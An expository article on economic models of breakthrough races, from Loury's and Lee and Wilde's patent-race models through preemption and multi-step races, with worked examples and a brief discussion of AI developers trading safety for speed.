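# Races to a single breakthrough, from patent races to AI development

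## What a breakthrough race is and how to calculate with random arrival times

A breakthrough race is a contest in which several competitors work toward the same discovery, nobody knows when it will come, and whoever gets there first takes most or all of the reward. The standard example is firms pursuing the same patent. Economists began to model such races in 1979 to learn how competition affects spending on research and development (R&D), and since 2013 other researchers have adapted the models to competition among developers of artificial intelligence. Much of this work is about how an additional competitor or a larger reward affects each competitor's effort, the speed of the whole field and the risk that the field creates.

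### The parts of a race

Loury (1979) set out the basic model in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Several racers, here identical firms, pursue one discovery. The first to make it wins a prize, $V$, and in the simplest version the others get nothing. Each racer chooses how much effort to make, and effort raises its arrival rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the breakthrough, given that nobody has yet. Effort also costs money, and beyond some point each extra unit of spending adds less to the rate than the unit before.

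Ordinary competition becomes a race when there is a jump in payoff between first and second place. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) points out that a patent does not always stop rivals from imitating the winner. Even so, a firm that arrives the day after its rival does much worse than one that arrives the day before.

In a breakthrough race, the achievement is fixed and effort brings forward the date when someone reaches it. The Ansari X Prize, announced in 1996, was a race in this sense because it was for the first non-governmental organisation to launch a reusable crewed spacecraft into space twice within two weeks. In 2004 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held a competition for the fastest driverless car over a 142-mile course. That was not a breakthrough race, because the date was fixed and effort went into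 improving the entry. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) mentions both competitions.

The odds of winning can follow the same formula in a race and a tournament. Suppose that each unit of effort in a tournament gives one random draw from a pool of ideas and that the best idea wins. A contestant's chance of winning is then its share of all the draws, and Drugov and colleagues show that Loury's race leads to the same rule. The choice between the two formats still matters in practice to anyone who runs a competition. *A comparison of races and tournaments in the field*, by Blasco, Boudreau and colleagues, suggests that a race may save the cost of attracting too many participants.

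A breakthrough race also differs from a race along a visible track, where everybody can see who leads and adjusts to it. Harris and Vickers modelled patent competition as a tug-of-war of this kind between two firms in 1987, and *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) describes and develops their model. A breakthrough race in its basic form has no positions. Fudenberg and colleagues refused to call the early patent models races because in them "no firm can ever pull ahead".

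### Waiting without memory

The reason lies in how these models treat time. Cut each year into many short intervals, say $m$ of them, and let a racer succeed in each interval with the small chance $\lambda/m$, where $\lambda$ is its arrival rate. The chance that it still has nothing after $t$ years is $(1-\lambda/m)^{mt}$. As the intervals shrink, this approaches

$$P(T>t)=e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $T$ is the date of success. Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time, and its mean is $1/\lambda$. A racer with a rate of 0.2 a year therefore waits five years on average. Its chance of success within the first year is $1-e^{-0.2}$, about 18% (a rate of 0.2 is not quite a probability of 20%), and it has a 14% chance of still waiting after ten years.

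An exponential waiting time is memoryless, meaning that the time already spent waiting doesn't change the distribution of the time remaining. Sheffield, in *Exponential random variables*, a lecture at MIT, compares this to tossing a coin until it lands heads, where the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half after five tails in a row. If $s$ years have passed without success, the chance of waiting at least $t$ more is $e^{-\lambda(s+t)}/e^{-\lambda s}=e^{-\lambda t}$, the same as at the start. Sigman (2016), in *Review of the exponential distribution*, proves that no other continuous waiting time has this property.

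An exponential waiting time is a strong assumption about research. It implies that a team that has failed for ten years has the same chance of success next month as a team that started this morning with the same rate. The first team has learned nothing from its failures, but it also has no reason to be discouraged by them. The assumption keeps the model simple because the race looks the same on every date until someone wins, so a racer that chose its best effort at the start has no reason to revise it. Fudenberg and colleagues instead let the arrival rate grow with experience. An exponential waiting time also implies that the breakthrough eventually comes. *Distributional Competition* (2026) is more general, since it lets firms choose among whole distributions of breakthrough times, including ones in which the breakthrough may never come.

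### Three facts about arrival rates

When several racers compete, racer $i$ has rate $\lambda_i$, and $\Lambda$ is the sum of all the rates. We assume the racers' luck is independent, so one racer's failure gives no information about another's prospects.

Because the racers succeed independently, the probability that nobody has succeeded by time $t$ is the product of $e^{-\lambda_1 t}$, $e^{-\lambda_2 t}$ and so on. This product is $e^{-\Lambda t}$, where $\Lambda$ is the sum of the racers' rates. The wait for the first breakthrough is therefore also exponential, with rate $\Lambda$ and mean $1/\Lambda$.

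Racer $i$ wins with probability $\lambda_i/\Lambda$. In any short moment $dt$ its chance of success is $\lambda_i\,dt$, while the chance that anybody succeeds is $\Lambda\,dt$, and the ratio between them never changes. It follows that knowing who won gives no information about how long the race took. Sigman draws the odd-sounding consequence that a slow racer, in the cases where it wins, wins just as early on average as a fast one. (It can only win the race if it happens to be quick.)

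The last fact puts a value on the prize today. Money that arrives later is worth less now, and a discount rate $r$ shrinks a payment at time $t$ by the factor $e^{-rt}$. The chance that nobody has succeeded by $t$ and that racer $i$ then does so is $\lambda_i e^{-\Lambda t}\,dt$. Adding up over all dates gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,V\,\lambda_i e^{-\Lambda t}\,dt=\frac{\lambda_i V}{r+\Lambda}.$$

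Lee and Wilde (1980) use this expression in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply to Loury under the same main title. The discount rate $r$ is added to the rivals' rates in the denominator, so impatience lowers the value of the prize to a racer exactly as an additional rival with rate $r$ would. With very patient racers, $r$ drops out and each racer's prospect is its chance of winning times the prize. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that if a racer's rate is also proportional to its spending, the race is equivalent to a Tullock contest, a kind of lottery in which each player's chance of winning is its share of total spending.

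If three racers have rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 a year, the total rate is 0.4, so the first breakthrough comes after 2.5 years on average. The fastest racer alone would take five years on average. The racers' chances of winning are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. With a prize of 10 and a discount rate of 0.05, the third racer's expected discounted prize is $0.2\times10/0.45$, or about 4.4, before costs. The table compares this race with two variations.

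| Situation | Total rate | Mean wait | Third racer's chance | Third racer's prospect | All rivals' prospects together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 50% | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| A fourth racer joins with rate 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 years | 40% | 3.64 | 5.45 |
| Third racer doubles its rate, no fourth racer | 0.6 | 1.7 years | 67% | 6.15 | 3.08 |

In the last row, the third racer gains 1.71 by doubling its rate, but its rivals lose 1.37 between them. Only 0.34 of the gain comes from an earlier breakthrough, and the rest is a transfer from the rivals. *Distributional Competition* locates the conflict between private and public interest in this transfer, because a firm cares about winning the whole prize, while a planner who cared about society as a whole would count only the time saved.

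### Costs and the losing payoff

Racers pay in two ways. An up-front cost, written $F$, falls due once at the start, however long the race lasts; building a laboratory is an example. A running cost, written $c$ per year, continues until somebody wins, as salaries do. Nobody knows in advance how many years of salaries the race will take, but the expected bill in today's money is $c/(r+\Lambda)$. Lee and Wilde subtract both costs, which makes the race worth

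$$\frac{\lambda_i V-c}{r+\Lambda}-F$$

to racer $i$. If the third racer in the example pays a running cost of 1 a year, its expected bill is 2.22, half of its prospect. When the fourth racer joins, that bill falls to 1.82, because the race will probably end sooner. An up-front cost of 2 would remain 2.

Whether a racer should compete at all also depends on the type of cost. With only a running cost, competing is profitable whenever $\lambda_i V$ exceeds $c$, regardless of the number of rivals. With an up-front cost, enough rivals will make any race unprofitable. So the prize-to-cost ratio, the prize divided by the cost of competing for it, means little unless we know which cost it uses. Loury's racers pay up front, and the effect of extra racers on effort depends on which type of cost they pay.

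Losers do not always go home with nothing. The losing payoff, written $L$, is what a racer gets when a rival wins. It is positive if the losers can copy the discovery or share in its benefits; in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023), for instance, each loser receives a reward at the moment of the breakthrough. It is negative if the winner's product ruins the losers' existing business. Since rivals succeed at the combined rate $\Lambda-\lambda_i$, the value of the race becomes

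$$\frac{\lambda_i V+(\Lambda-\lambda_i)L-c}{r+\Lambda}-F.$$

A losing payoff of 2 would add 0.89 to the third racer's prospect, and one of −2 would take the same amount away.

### How racers choose their effort

So far the arrival rates have been given, but each racer chooses its own, and its best choice depends on what the others do. The usual tool for such problems is the Nash equilibrium, introduced in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A combination is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is symmetric if identical racers all make the same choice.

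Suppose two racers compete for a prize of 10, again with a discount rate of 0.05, no up-front cost and nothing for the loser. Each can run a slow programme, with a rate of 0.1 and a running cost of 0.2 a year, or a fast one, with a rate of 0.2 and a running cost of 0.7 a year. If both run the slow programme, the race is worth $(1-0.2)/0.25=3.2$ to each. If one switches to the fast programme, its value rises to 3.71 and the other's falls to 2.29. If the other then switches too, both end up with 2.89. Each racer therefore does better with the fast programme whichever one its rival runs, so the only equilibrium is for both to run it. Compared with both running the slow programme, the mean wait falls from five years to two and a half, and the value to each racer falls from 3.2 to 2.89.

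Shirking means withholding research effort that one could supply, as a racer does by going slow when it could go fast. In *Chasing Contests* (2024), effort is either on or off, and a contestant has no chance of a breakthrough while shirking. The term implies no blame, and in the example both racers would have been better off if both had shirked. A racer free-rides when it shirks because a rival's work or success also benefits it. This is tempting mainly when the payoff from losing is positive.

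A racer that cuts safety takes effort away from making a technology safe in order to develop it faster, which raises its arrival rate, whereas shirking lowers it. The distinction matters most in models of AI races, where a breakthrough can cause harm as well as win a prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, treats the reward for speed and the hazard separately. In some of these models, any one racer can set off a shared disaster, which destroys every racer's payoff. Developers may then have a reason for pacing, which means developing more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. Pacing lowers the arrival rate just as shirking does, but the extra time goes into safety.

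An extra racer therefore adds its own rate to the total and may also change the rates the others choose. Suppose a third firm joins two that each have a rate of 0.2 a year. If all three run at that rate, the mean wait drops from 2.5 years to about 1.7. If the newcomer instead makes the race so unattractive that every firm settles at a rate below 0.133, the total falls below 0.4 and the breakthrough comes later on average than it would have with two firms. Arithmetic alone can't settle which happens, because that depends on how each firm's best effort changes when it has one more rival. A newcomer also adds one more possible source of disaster, and it may change how much safety the others are willing to give up for speed.

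## Whether more racers means more effort from each (1979–1980)

Loury's paper began with an old dispute about monopoly. Economists in a tradition going back to Adam Smith recommend restraining monopolies, while Joseph Schumpeter held that firms innovate only because they hope for a temporary monopoly. Earlier studies had suggested that a level of competition between monopoly and perfect competition is best for R&D. Using the race model, Loury found that as more firms join, each invests less but the breakthrough comes sooner. A year later, Lee and Wilde changed one assumption, about when the firms pay, and found that each firm works harder as more join.

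### Paying at the start

In Loury's model, a firm makes a single up-front payment that sets its arrival rate for the rest of the race. It can't recover the money, even if a rival wins the next day. Loury allowed the returns to research spending to increase at first and then diminish. In a simpler case, they diminish throughout. Suppose $n$ identical firms compete for the prize $V$, and a rate of $\lambda$ costs $k\lambda^2/2$ up front, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost.

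Before costs, each firm's prospect is $G=\lambda V/(r+\Lambda)$, where $r$ is the discount rate and $\Lambda$ the sum of all the rates. The firm raises its own rate until the last unit only just pays for itself:

$$\frac{V-G}{r+\Lambda}=k\lambda.$$

The right side is the cost of that last unit. On the left, $1/(r+\Lambda)$ is the expected length of the race, with later years discounted, which is how long the unit has to work. If the unit succeeds, the firm collects $V$ but gives up $G$, because its chance of winning later ends with the race.

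An additional rival changes both parts of the left side. It lowers $G$, which makes an immediate win more attractive, and it shortens the race, which gives the extra unit less time to work. When discounting is negligible, $G$ is $V/n$ and the race lasts $1/(n\lambda)$ on average, so the last unit brings in $V(n-1)/(n^2\lambda)$. In units of $V/\lambda$ that is 0.25 with two firms, 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five. The shorter race matters more, and the firms cut their rates. Solving for the symmetric equilibrium gives

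$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{V}{k}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n}.$$

With 2, 3 and 5 firms, each firm's rate is 0.50, 0.47 and 0.40 in units of $\sqrt{V/k}$. The total still rises, from 1.0 to 1.41 and 2.0, so five firms take half as long on average as two. For the general case, Loury has to assume that when one firm increases its effort, the others cut theirs only a little.

Effort per firm starts to decline only when a third firm joins. Loury shows that a firm responds to more effort from its rivals by raising its own whenever its rate exceeds the rivals' combined rate plus the discount rate. Among identical firms, only a monopolist can meet this condition. If $V/k$ is 1 and the discount rate is 0.05, a firm alone chooses a rate of 0.34, two firms choose 0.50 each, and three choose 0.47 each. A monopolist can work more slowly because no rival can take the prize, so it speeds up when the first competitor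 enters.

### Paying until somebody wins

Lee and Wilde's firms pay both an up-front cost and a running cost, but only the running cost buys speed. The up-front cost therefore affects whether a firm enters but not how hard it works. Let the running cost be $c\lambda^2/2$ per year, where $c$ is now a coefficient that sets the price of speed. Once a firm has paid to enter, the race is worth $W=(\lambda V-c\lambda^2/2)/(r+\Lambda)$ to it, and its best rate satisfies

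$$\frac{V-W}{r+\Lambda}=\frac{c\lambda}{r+\Lambda}.$$

The length of the race now appears on both sides. A rival that shortens the race leaves the extra unit of rate less time to succeed, but it also spares the firm part of the bill for it, and the two effects cancel. What remains is $V-W=c\lambda$. An additional rival lowers $W$, the value of staying in the race, so a win gains the firm more and it pushes harder. With negligible discounting the solution is

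$$\lambda=\frac{V}{c}\cdot\frac{2(n-1)}{2n-1},\qquad W=\frac{V}{2n-1}.$$

Each firm's rate is $0.67\,V/c$ with 2 firms, $0.80\,V/c$ with 3 and $0.89\,V/c$ with 5. As the number of firms grows, the rate approaches $V/c$, which is what a firm would choose if it valued only its chance of winning at this moment.

The table sets the two cases side by side. It gives rates in the units above and spending as a fraction of the prize.

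| Firms | Up-front cost: rate of each | Total rate | Spending of each | Running cost: rate of each | Total rate | Expected spending of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.111 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.080 | 0.89 | 4.44 | 0.089 |

The spending columns show less disagreement between the two models. When firms pay running costs, each firm's yearly budget rises as rivals join, but the race ends so much sooner that the firm expects to spend less in total, as in Loury's model. The models differ on how intensely a firm works during the race. Anyone comparing them with data therefore has to decide whether effort means the annual research budget or the total cost of the project.

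Most research programmes probably involve both up-front costs, such as a building, and continuing costs, such as salaries. If speed requires both kinds of spending, each firm's effort can rise and then fall as more firms join the race. With $V$, $k$ and $c$ all equal to 1 and negligible discounting, each firm's rate is 0.347 with two firms, 0.353 with three and 0.320 with five. Once the field is large enough, adding firms always reduces each firm's effort, because the race becomes too short to repay the up-front cost.

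Lee and Wilde's result requires that a rival's success end the other racers' spending, as well as that racers pay as they go. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, study players who pay for each random draw from a pool of possible results and stop when they are satisfied, after which the best result wins a fixed prize. Nobody's success ends the search for the others, so an extra rival only reduces a player's chance of winning. In equilibrium each player accepts a draw with probability $nc/V$, where $n$ is the number of players, $V$ is the value of the prize and $c$ is here the cost of one draw. If the prize is worth the cost of 100 draws, each player makes 50 draws on average when there are two players and 20 when there are five.

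Ozdenoren and Erkurt get a different answer when each player may take only a limited number of draws. Players can then no longer compete away all their profit, and if draws are cheap, an extra rival makes them hold out for better results. Curtis Taylor concluded in 1995 that more contestants always make each one less selective, which Ozdenoren and Erkurt attribute to a term missing from his derivation.

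### What a larger prize does

The two formulas also differ in how effort responds to the prize-to-cost ratio. In Loury's, where firms pay up front, effort rises with the square root of $V/k$, so doubling the prize raises every rate by 41%. In Lee and Wilde's, where firms pay as they go, effort rises in proportion to $V/c$, so doubling the prize doubles every rate.

The reason is again the length of the race. When all firms speed up, the race gets shorter, so an up-front investment has less time to pay off, which discourages firms from investing. A running cost, however, also stops sooner. These powers come from assuming quadratic costs. If costs rose with the cube of the rate, effort would follow the cube root of the ratio with up-front costs and the square root with running costs, so the gap between the two cases would narrow.

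Doubling the prize doubles expected spending in both cases. With running costs, yearly spending quadruples but the race lasts half as long. Halving the cost of research ($k$ or $c$) raises the rates as much as doubling the prize does, but the firms' expected spending on the race stays the same because they use the whole saving to go faster.

### How many firms can enter

The prize-to-cost ratio also limits the number of racers, provided that entering has an up-front price. Suppose every firm that enters pays a fee $F$ and then has a fixed rate $\lambda$. With $n$ firms each can expect $\lambda V/(r+n\lambda)$, which covers the fee as long as

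$$n\le\frac{V}{F}-\frac{r}{\lambda}.$$

If the prize is ten times the fee, the discount rate is 0.05 and the arrival rate is 0.1, the right side is 9.5, so nine firms can break even. With a fee of 1, each of the nine firms expects discounted winnings of 1.05. A tenth firm would lower this to 0.95 for each, which is less than the fee.

A running fee doesn't limit the number of firms in this way. If each firm pays $f$ a year and nothing to enter, its race is worth $(\lambda V-f)/(r+n\lambda)$, so extra rivals shrink a profit but never turn it into a loss. In the same example, where $\lambda V$ is 1 a year, a fee of 0.8 a year makes the race worth 0.80 to each of two firms, 0.21 to each of nine and 0.04 to each of fifty. The fiftieth firm is unlikely to win, but it also expects to pay the fee for only a few months. If firms pay both kinds of fee, their number is limited again, and more strictly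 than with an up-front fee alone. An up-front fee of 1 and a running fee of 0.5 leave room for four firms.

When the firms also choose their rates, their spending on speed uses up part of the prize, so fewer can enter. With the quadratic costs above, negligible discounting and an entry fee of a tenth of the prize, five firms can enter, whether they pay for speed up front or as they go.

Loury's model has no separate entry fee. If returns to research diminish from the first dollar, a firm can always enter with a tiny programme and make a small profit, so there is no limit to the number of firms that enter. If small programmes achieve very little, entry stops at a finite number, and every firm spends less than the amount that would buy the most speed per dollar. Loury called this excess capacity, since fewer and larger programmes could produce the same overall speed for less money. Lee and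 Wilde found that this result, too, depends on when the firms pay. In their version, a firm that has to recover an entry fee expands its programme beyond the point where a dollar of running cost buys the most speed.

### Too much effort and too many firms

Loury disagrees with Lee and Wilde about effort, but they reach the same two conclusions about waste. With a given number of firms, each firm does more research than would be best for the firms together, and free entry then brings in too many firms. These conclusions need more assumptions than the results about effort.

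The excess effort arises because a firm that speeds up ignores what its rivals lose. Suppose two firms race for a prize of 10, with $k$ equal to 10 and a discount rate of 0.05. Each chooses a rate of 0.50 and pays up front, the breakthrough takes a year on average, and the race is worth 3.5 to each firm. If they could commit to a joint plan, they would both choose a rate of 0.22, the breakthrough would take about 2.3 years on average, and the race would be worth 4.2 to each. Without that commitment, neither would keep to the plan, because each would gain by speeding up.

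*Distributional Competition* (2026) tests how far this conclusion depends on exponential waiting times. In its model, each firm chooses a whole distribution of breakthrough times instead of an arrival rate, and its cost depends on the entire distribution. The paper proves that, under conditions that include rising costs of acceleration, each firm is at least as likely to have succeeded by any given date as it would be under the best common distribution. Breakthroughs therefore come too early by this standard.

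The proof compares the private and the social value of succeeding at a date $t$. With the prize set at 1 and $H(s)$ for the probability that any one rival has succeeded by date $s$, these are

$$e^{-rt}\,(1-H(t))^{n-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_t^\infty r\,e^{-rs}\,(1-H(s))^{n-1}\,ds.$$

A firm that succeeds at time $t$ collects the discounted prize if no rival has succeeded first. Society gains only from having the breakthrough between $t$ and the date when a rival would have succeeded anyway. If the discount rate is $r$ and the rivals have exponential waiting times with a combined rate $a$, the social value is always $r/(r+a)$ times the private value. With $r = 0.05$ and $a = 0.2$, that is one fifth. Because the theorem takes the number of firms as given, it generalises the finding of excess effort but does not show whether more rivals would make each firm faster or slower.

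Similarly, a firm deciding whether to enter compares the fee with its expected share of the prize, which is the average over all firms, while society gains only what the firm adds to the total. *On the Direction of Innovation* explains excessive entry into patent races by this gap between the average and marginal value of an entrant. In the example with room for nine firms, the ninth expects 1.05 but adds only 0.06 to the expected discounted value of the breakthrough, and the rest comes out of the other eight firms' expected shares. Two firms would be best, with a combined value of 6.0 after fees, while free entry leaves nine firms with a combined 0.47.

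Over-entry at fixed rates depends on the up-front fee. If the nine firms paid only a running fee, each newcomer would raise the yearly bill but shorten the race, and the combined value would rise with each firm whose expected yearly winnings exceeded its fee. Duplication wastes much less money when all the firms can stop paying as soon as one succeeds than when each has to build its own laboratory.

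Both kinds of waste also depend on the assumption that the winner's prize equals the discovery's full social value. Patents expire and consumers often pay less than a new product is worth to them, so the social value may be larger. Effort by a given number of firms is excessive only while the social value is less than $(r+a)/r$ times the prize, where $a$ is again the combined rate of a firm's rivals. For the two firms above, each with a rate of 0.50, that multiple is 11. The ninth entrant would be worth its fee only if the social value were more than 16 times the prize. These thresholds are high, but they depend heavily on the discount rate. At a discount rate of 0.25 instead of 0.05, a social value of three times the prize would justify the two firms' rates of 0.50.

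Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, separate two kinds of competition that the race model treats as one. They find that competition in selling today's products lowers innovation compared with monopoly, while competition in research raises it, possibly beyond the best level for society. They also compare the speed of research, the number of independent laboratories and the riskiness of the projects, and find that markets may do research too fast and with too little risk. More laboratories therefore need not mean a wider range of approaches. Under some conditions, a monopolist finds it worthwhile to get ahead of potential competitors and keeps its monopoly, so free entry does not produce a crowded race.

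In a later model, *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz reach the opposite conclusion about both the effect of the number of firms and waste. The market determines how many projects firms run and how much effort they put into each. Neither depends on the number of firms, and the market does less research than would be best for society. Counting firms can thus be misleading when one firm may run several projects. In Loury's model each firm runs only one project, so a new firm is also a new project.

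### When luck has a heavy tail

In both 1979–1980 models, the total rate rises with the number of firms, even when each firm slows down. This does not hold for all contests. Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, examine contests in which each player's result is effort plus luck and the best result wins. A little more effort changes the outcome only if a player is almost level with the best of the others. With more players, the best of the others has usually had better luck, so the incentive to add effort depends on how likely a player is to have luck that good. If luck is uniform, so that every value within a range is equally likely, the number of players does not affect how much effort each one makes.

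Total effort depends on the failure rate of luck, which is the chance that a player's luck stops at a certain level, given that it has reached that level. If luck is normally distributed, the failure rate rises at higher levels of luck, and total effort increases as players join, at least when the cost of effort is quadratic. The failure rate falls for a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, so a player who has already been very lucky may well turn out to be far luckier still. The winner is then often so far ahead that nobody's extra effort would have mattered.

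Suppose the chance that a player's luck exceeds $x$ is $1/x$ for every $x$ above 1, which is a very heavy tail. With a prize of 1 and an effort cost of half the square of effort, each of $n$ players exerts effort $2/(n(n+1))$ under Ryvkin and Drugov's formula. Total effort falls from 0.67 with two players to 0.50 with three and 0.33 with five, so someone who wanted to maximize it would limit the number of players.

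Loury's race falls on the other side of this divide. Drugov and Ryvkin (2019), in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*, show that a contest in which each player's chance of winning is proportional to effort is equivalent to one in which luck multiplies effort. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which the luck term follows a Gumbel distribution, whose failure rate rises. With negligible discounting, a race with exponential waiting times is a contest of this kind. Their equilibrium condition, applied to a rate $\lambda$ that costs $k\lambda^2/2$, gives the same equilibrium rate as before, $\sqrt{V/k}\cdot\sqrt{n-1}/n$.

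Ryvkin and Drugov's warning applies more directly to a contest for the best invention than to a race for a particular one. They cite evidence that the value of inventions has a heavy tail, because rare breakthroughs emerge from many failed attempts. In a breakthrough race, however, the discovery and the prize are fixed, and only the date of the discovery depends on luck.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt model a contest for the best invention, in which the sponsor cares about the quality of the winning result and not about effort as such. Two players are best whatever the distribution of quality if each can make unlimited draws from it. When each player has a limited number of draws, a heavy-tailed distribution favours a larger field, because every extra player adds another chance of an exceptional result. Ozdenoren and Erkurt compare this with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that funded many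 COVID-19 vaccine candidates in parallel when time was short.

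## Racers who see each other's progress (1982–1987)

The racers in the models of 1979 and 1980 choose their effort only once. A firm that can watch its rivals might instead speed up when they come close, or give up when they pull ahead. Economists who studied this during the 1980s found that one firm's lead can end the competition long before anyone makes the breakthrough.

### Why a rival's progress may not matter

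In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) let firms adjust their research spending at every moment. Each firm accumulates knowledge by spending, and it may base its spending on the date and on how much every firm already knows. In equilibrium, however, spending depends only on the date.

The reason is that the waiting time is memoryless. Vickers (1985) points out in *Patent Races and Market Structure* that a firm that has accumulated more knowledge is no closer to success, so its rivals have nothing to react to.

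Effort still changes over time because Reinganum's firms abandon the project if nobody has succeeded by a certain date. Suppose there are two firms with the same quadratic running costs as before, the winner keeps the whole prize, and there is no discounting. Each firm's rate is then about $0.67\,V/c$ long before the deadline, as in Lee and Wilde's model, and rises to $V/c$ at the deadline. The rate rises because a firm that wins today gives up its chance of winning later, and that chance is worth almost nothing when the deadline is near.

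Reinganum also agrees with Lee and Wilde that extra rivals make each firm work harder, as long as the winner keeps the whole prize. If imitators can share it, extra rivals may have the opposite effect. Vickers objects that Reinganum's firms discount their costs but not the prize. He finds that if they discount both and the deadline is far away, the model gives the same answer as Lee and Wilde's simpler one.

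A lead matters only if past work changes a firm's prospects. This happens if experience raises a firm's chance of making the discovery at any given moment, if the discovery takes several steps, or if all the firms need the same unknown amount of knowledge. In the last case, a firm that is behind has no chance of an immediate breakthrough, because the leader has already passed that firm's level of knowledge without making the discovery.

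### How a tiny lead can end a race

Preemption occurs when a firm keeps a rival out of a race by being ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that a very small lead can be enough, even if the timing of the breakthrough depends on luck.

In their first model, two firms can each either do research at a fixed intensity or drop out for good. A firm's arrival rate grows with the time it has spent on research. At first its expected winnings per year are less than its running cost, so early research is an investment. One firm alone would make a profit, but two firms that both stayed until the breakthrough would each expect a loss. Suppose firm A starts one day before firm B.

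The argument works backwards from a late date. If both firms keep working, A eventually has enough experience to break even from then on, even with B still in the race. From that date A will never quit. B has one day less experience and would still expect a loss, so it must quit. Just before that date, A knows it only has to hold out a little longer, while B knows that any money it spends on holding out will be wasted, so B quits then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, back to the start, so B never enters and A races alone, although B would have had almost an even chance of winning if both had stayed.

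This reasoning assumes that firms can't commit to a plan in advance. If B could commit to doing research whatever happened, A would leave instead. Fudenberg and colleagues rule out such threats by requiring each firm's plan to be its best choice at every point in the race, a condition known as subgame perfection. A's tiny lead also wouldn't drive B out if both firms could profit by staying.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes a race without luck, in which two firms take turns spending money to move toward a finishing line. If both are close enough to finish in one move for less than the prize is worth to them, whichever moves next wins. If only one is that close, it is safe, because its rival can't afford to finish in one move, and if the rival merely moved closer, the leader would finish at once. Given these safe positions, one can work out the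 positions from which a firm can afford to reach safety in one move, and then repeat the argument further from the line.

The winner therefore behaves for most of the race as if it had no rival. Competition can affect only its first move, which may have to be larger than it would otherwise choose. A firm that values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently can deter a rival that is closer to the finish line. In an example by Vickers, the turns are very short and both firms have the same technology. If progress rises with the square root of spending and the firms discount the future equally, a firm that values the prize four times as much can start almost twice as far from the line as its rival and still win unopposed.

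Vickers also considers a monopolist that wants only to stop a newcomer from making the discovery. The monopolist just has to reach a position from which it could beat the newcomer. The newcomer then gives up, the monopolist stops as well, and nobody makes the discovery.

### Steps that let a laggard overtake

The tiny lead is decisive because B can never get ahead of A. In their second model, Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two steps, such as finding a concept and turning it into a patentable design. A firm with less experience may get lucky and finish the first step before its rival, so it has a reason to enter.

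A simple version shows when a laggard stays in the race. Two firms must each complete two steps, and everyone can see when a firm completes one. While a firm is in the race, it completes steps at rate $\lambda$ and pays a running cost $f$ per year. There is no discounting, and a firm that quits can't return.

If both firms have one step left, each wins with probability 1/2 and the race lasts $1/(2\lambda)$ on average. Staying is worth $V/2-f/(2\lambda)$, which is positive if $\lambda V/f$ exceeds 1.

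Now suppose one firm has two steps left and its rival has one. The laggard has to complete the next step before its rival does, which has probability 1/2, and then win the tied race, which again has probability 1/2. Its chance of winning is therefore 1/4. It expects to pay for $1/(2\lambda)$ until the next step and, with probability 1/2, for another $1/(2\lambda)$ after that, or $3/(4\lambda)$ in all. Staying is worth

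$$\frac{V}{4}-\frac{3f}{4\lambda},$$

so the laggard stays only if $\lambda V/f$ exceeds 3. If the ratio is between 1 and 3, one step by either firm ends the competition, and the leader finishes alone. Whether the firms begin at all is a separate matter, because a project of two steps isn't worth starting, even for one firm alone, unless the ratio exceeds 2.

| $\lambda V/f$ | Both need two steps | One firm is a step ahead | Both need one step |
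|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Neither starts | Both quit | Both quit |
| 1 to 2 | Neither starts | The laggard quits | Both stay |
| 2 to 3 | Both start | The laggard quits | Both stay |
| Above 3 | Both start | Both stay | Both stay |

With a prize of 9, a rate of 0.5 a year and a running cost of 2 a year, the ratio is 2.25. If both firms always stayed until the end, the race would last two and a half years on average. Each would pay 5 for an even chance of winning 9, an expected loss of 0.5. Both firms still enter, because each knows that whoever loses the first step will quit. That step takes one year on average, so each firm expects to pay 2 for an even chance of continuing alone with a project worth 5. The race is therefore worth 0.5 to each firm at the start.

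The laggard's exit delays the breakthrough from an average of two and a half years to three. Doubling the prize to 18 would raise the ratio to 4.5, enough to keep the laggard in the race and remove the delay. In this example, a larger prize speeds up the discovery by keeping both firms working for longer, even though neither can change its own rate.

In the example, starting a little earlier gives a firm no advantage, because the rate on each step is constant. Fudenberg and colleagues also let the rate on the first step rise with experience, which restores the advantage of a head start. Depending on the prize and the costs, the firm that starts later may then stay out, compete for a limited time and quit, or continue unless its rival completes the first step early enough.

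### Progress that rivals see late

A firm that is behind can overtake the leader without any luck if the leader learns of the follower's progress too late to respond. In the third model of Fudenberg and colleagues, the first firm to accumulate a fixed amount of research wins. In each period a firm can do nothing, advance one unit or advance two, and two units cost more than twice as much as one. Firms see their rivals' past choices but not their current ones. If both firms reach the end in the same period, the one with more research wins, and if they have equal amounts, each has an even chance of winning.

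Suppose the prize is 10, and a firm can advance slowly, by one unit, at a cost of 0.5, or fast, by two units, at a cost of 2. The leader needs one more unit and the follower needs two. If the leader were certain to advance slowly, the follower could pay 2 to draw level and have an even chance of the prize. If the leader were certain to advance fast, the follower would quit, and the leader would have paid for speed it didn't need. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize. The leader advances slowly with probability 0.4, so the follower's expected profit from trying to catch up is zero. The follower quits with probability 0.7, which makes the leader indifferent between the two speeds.

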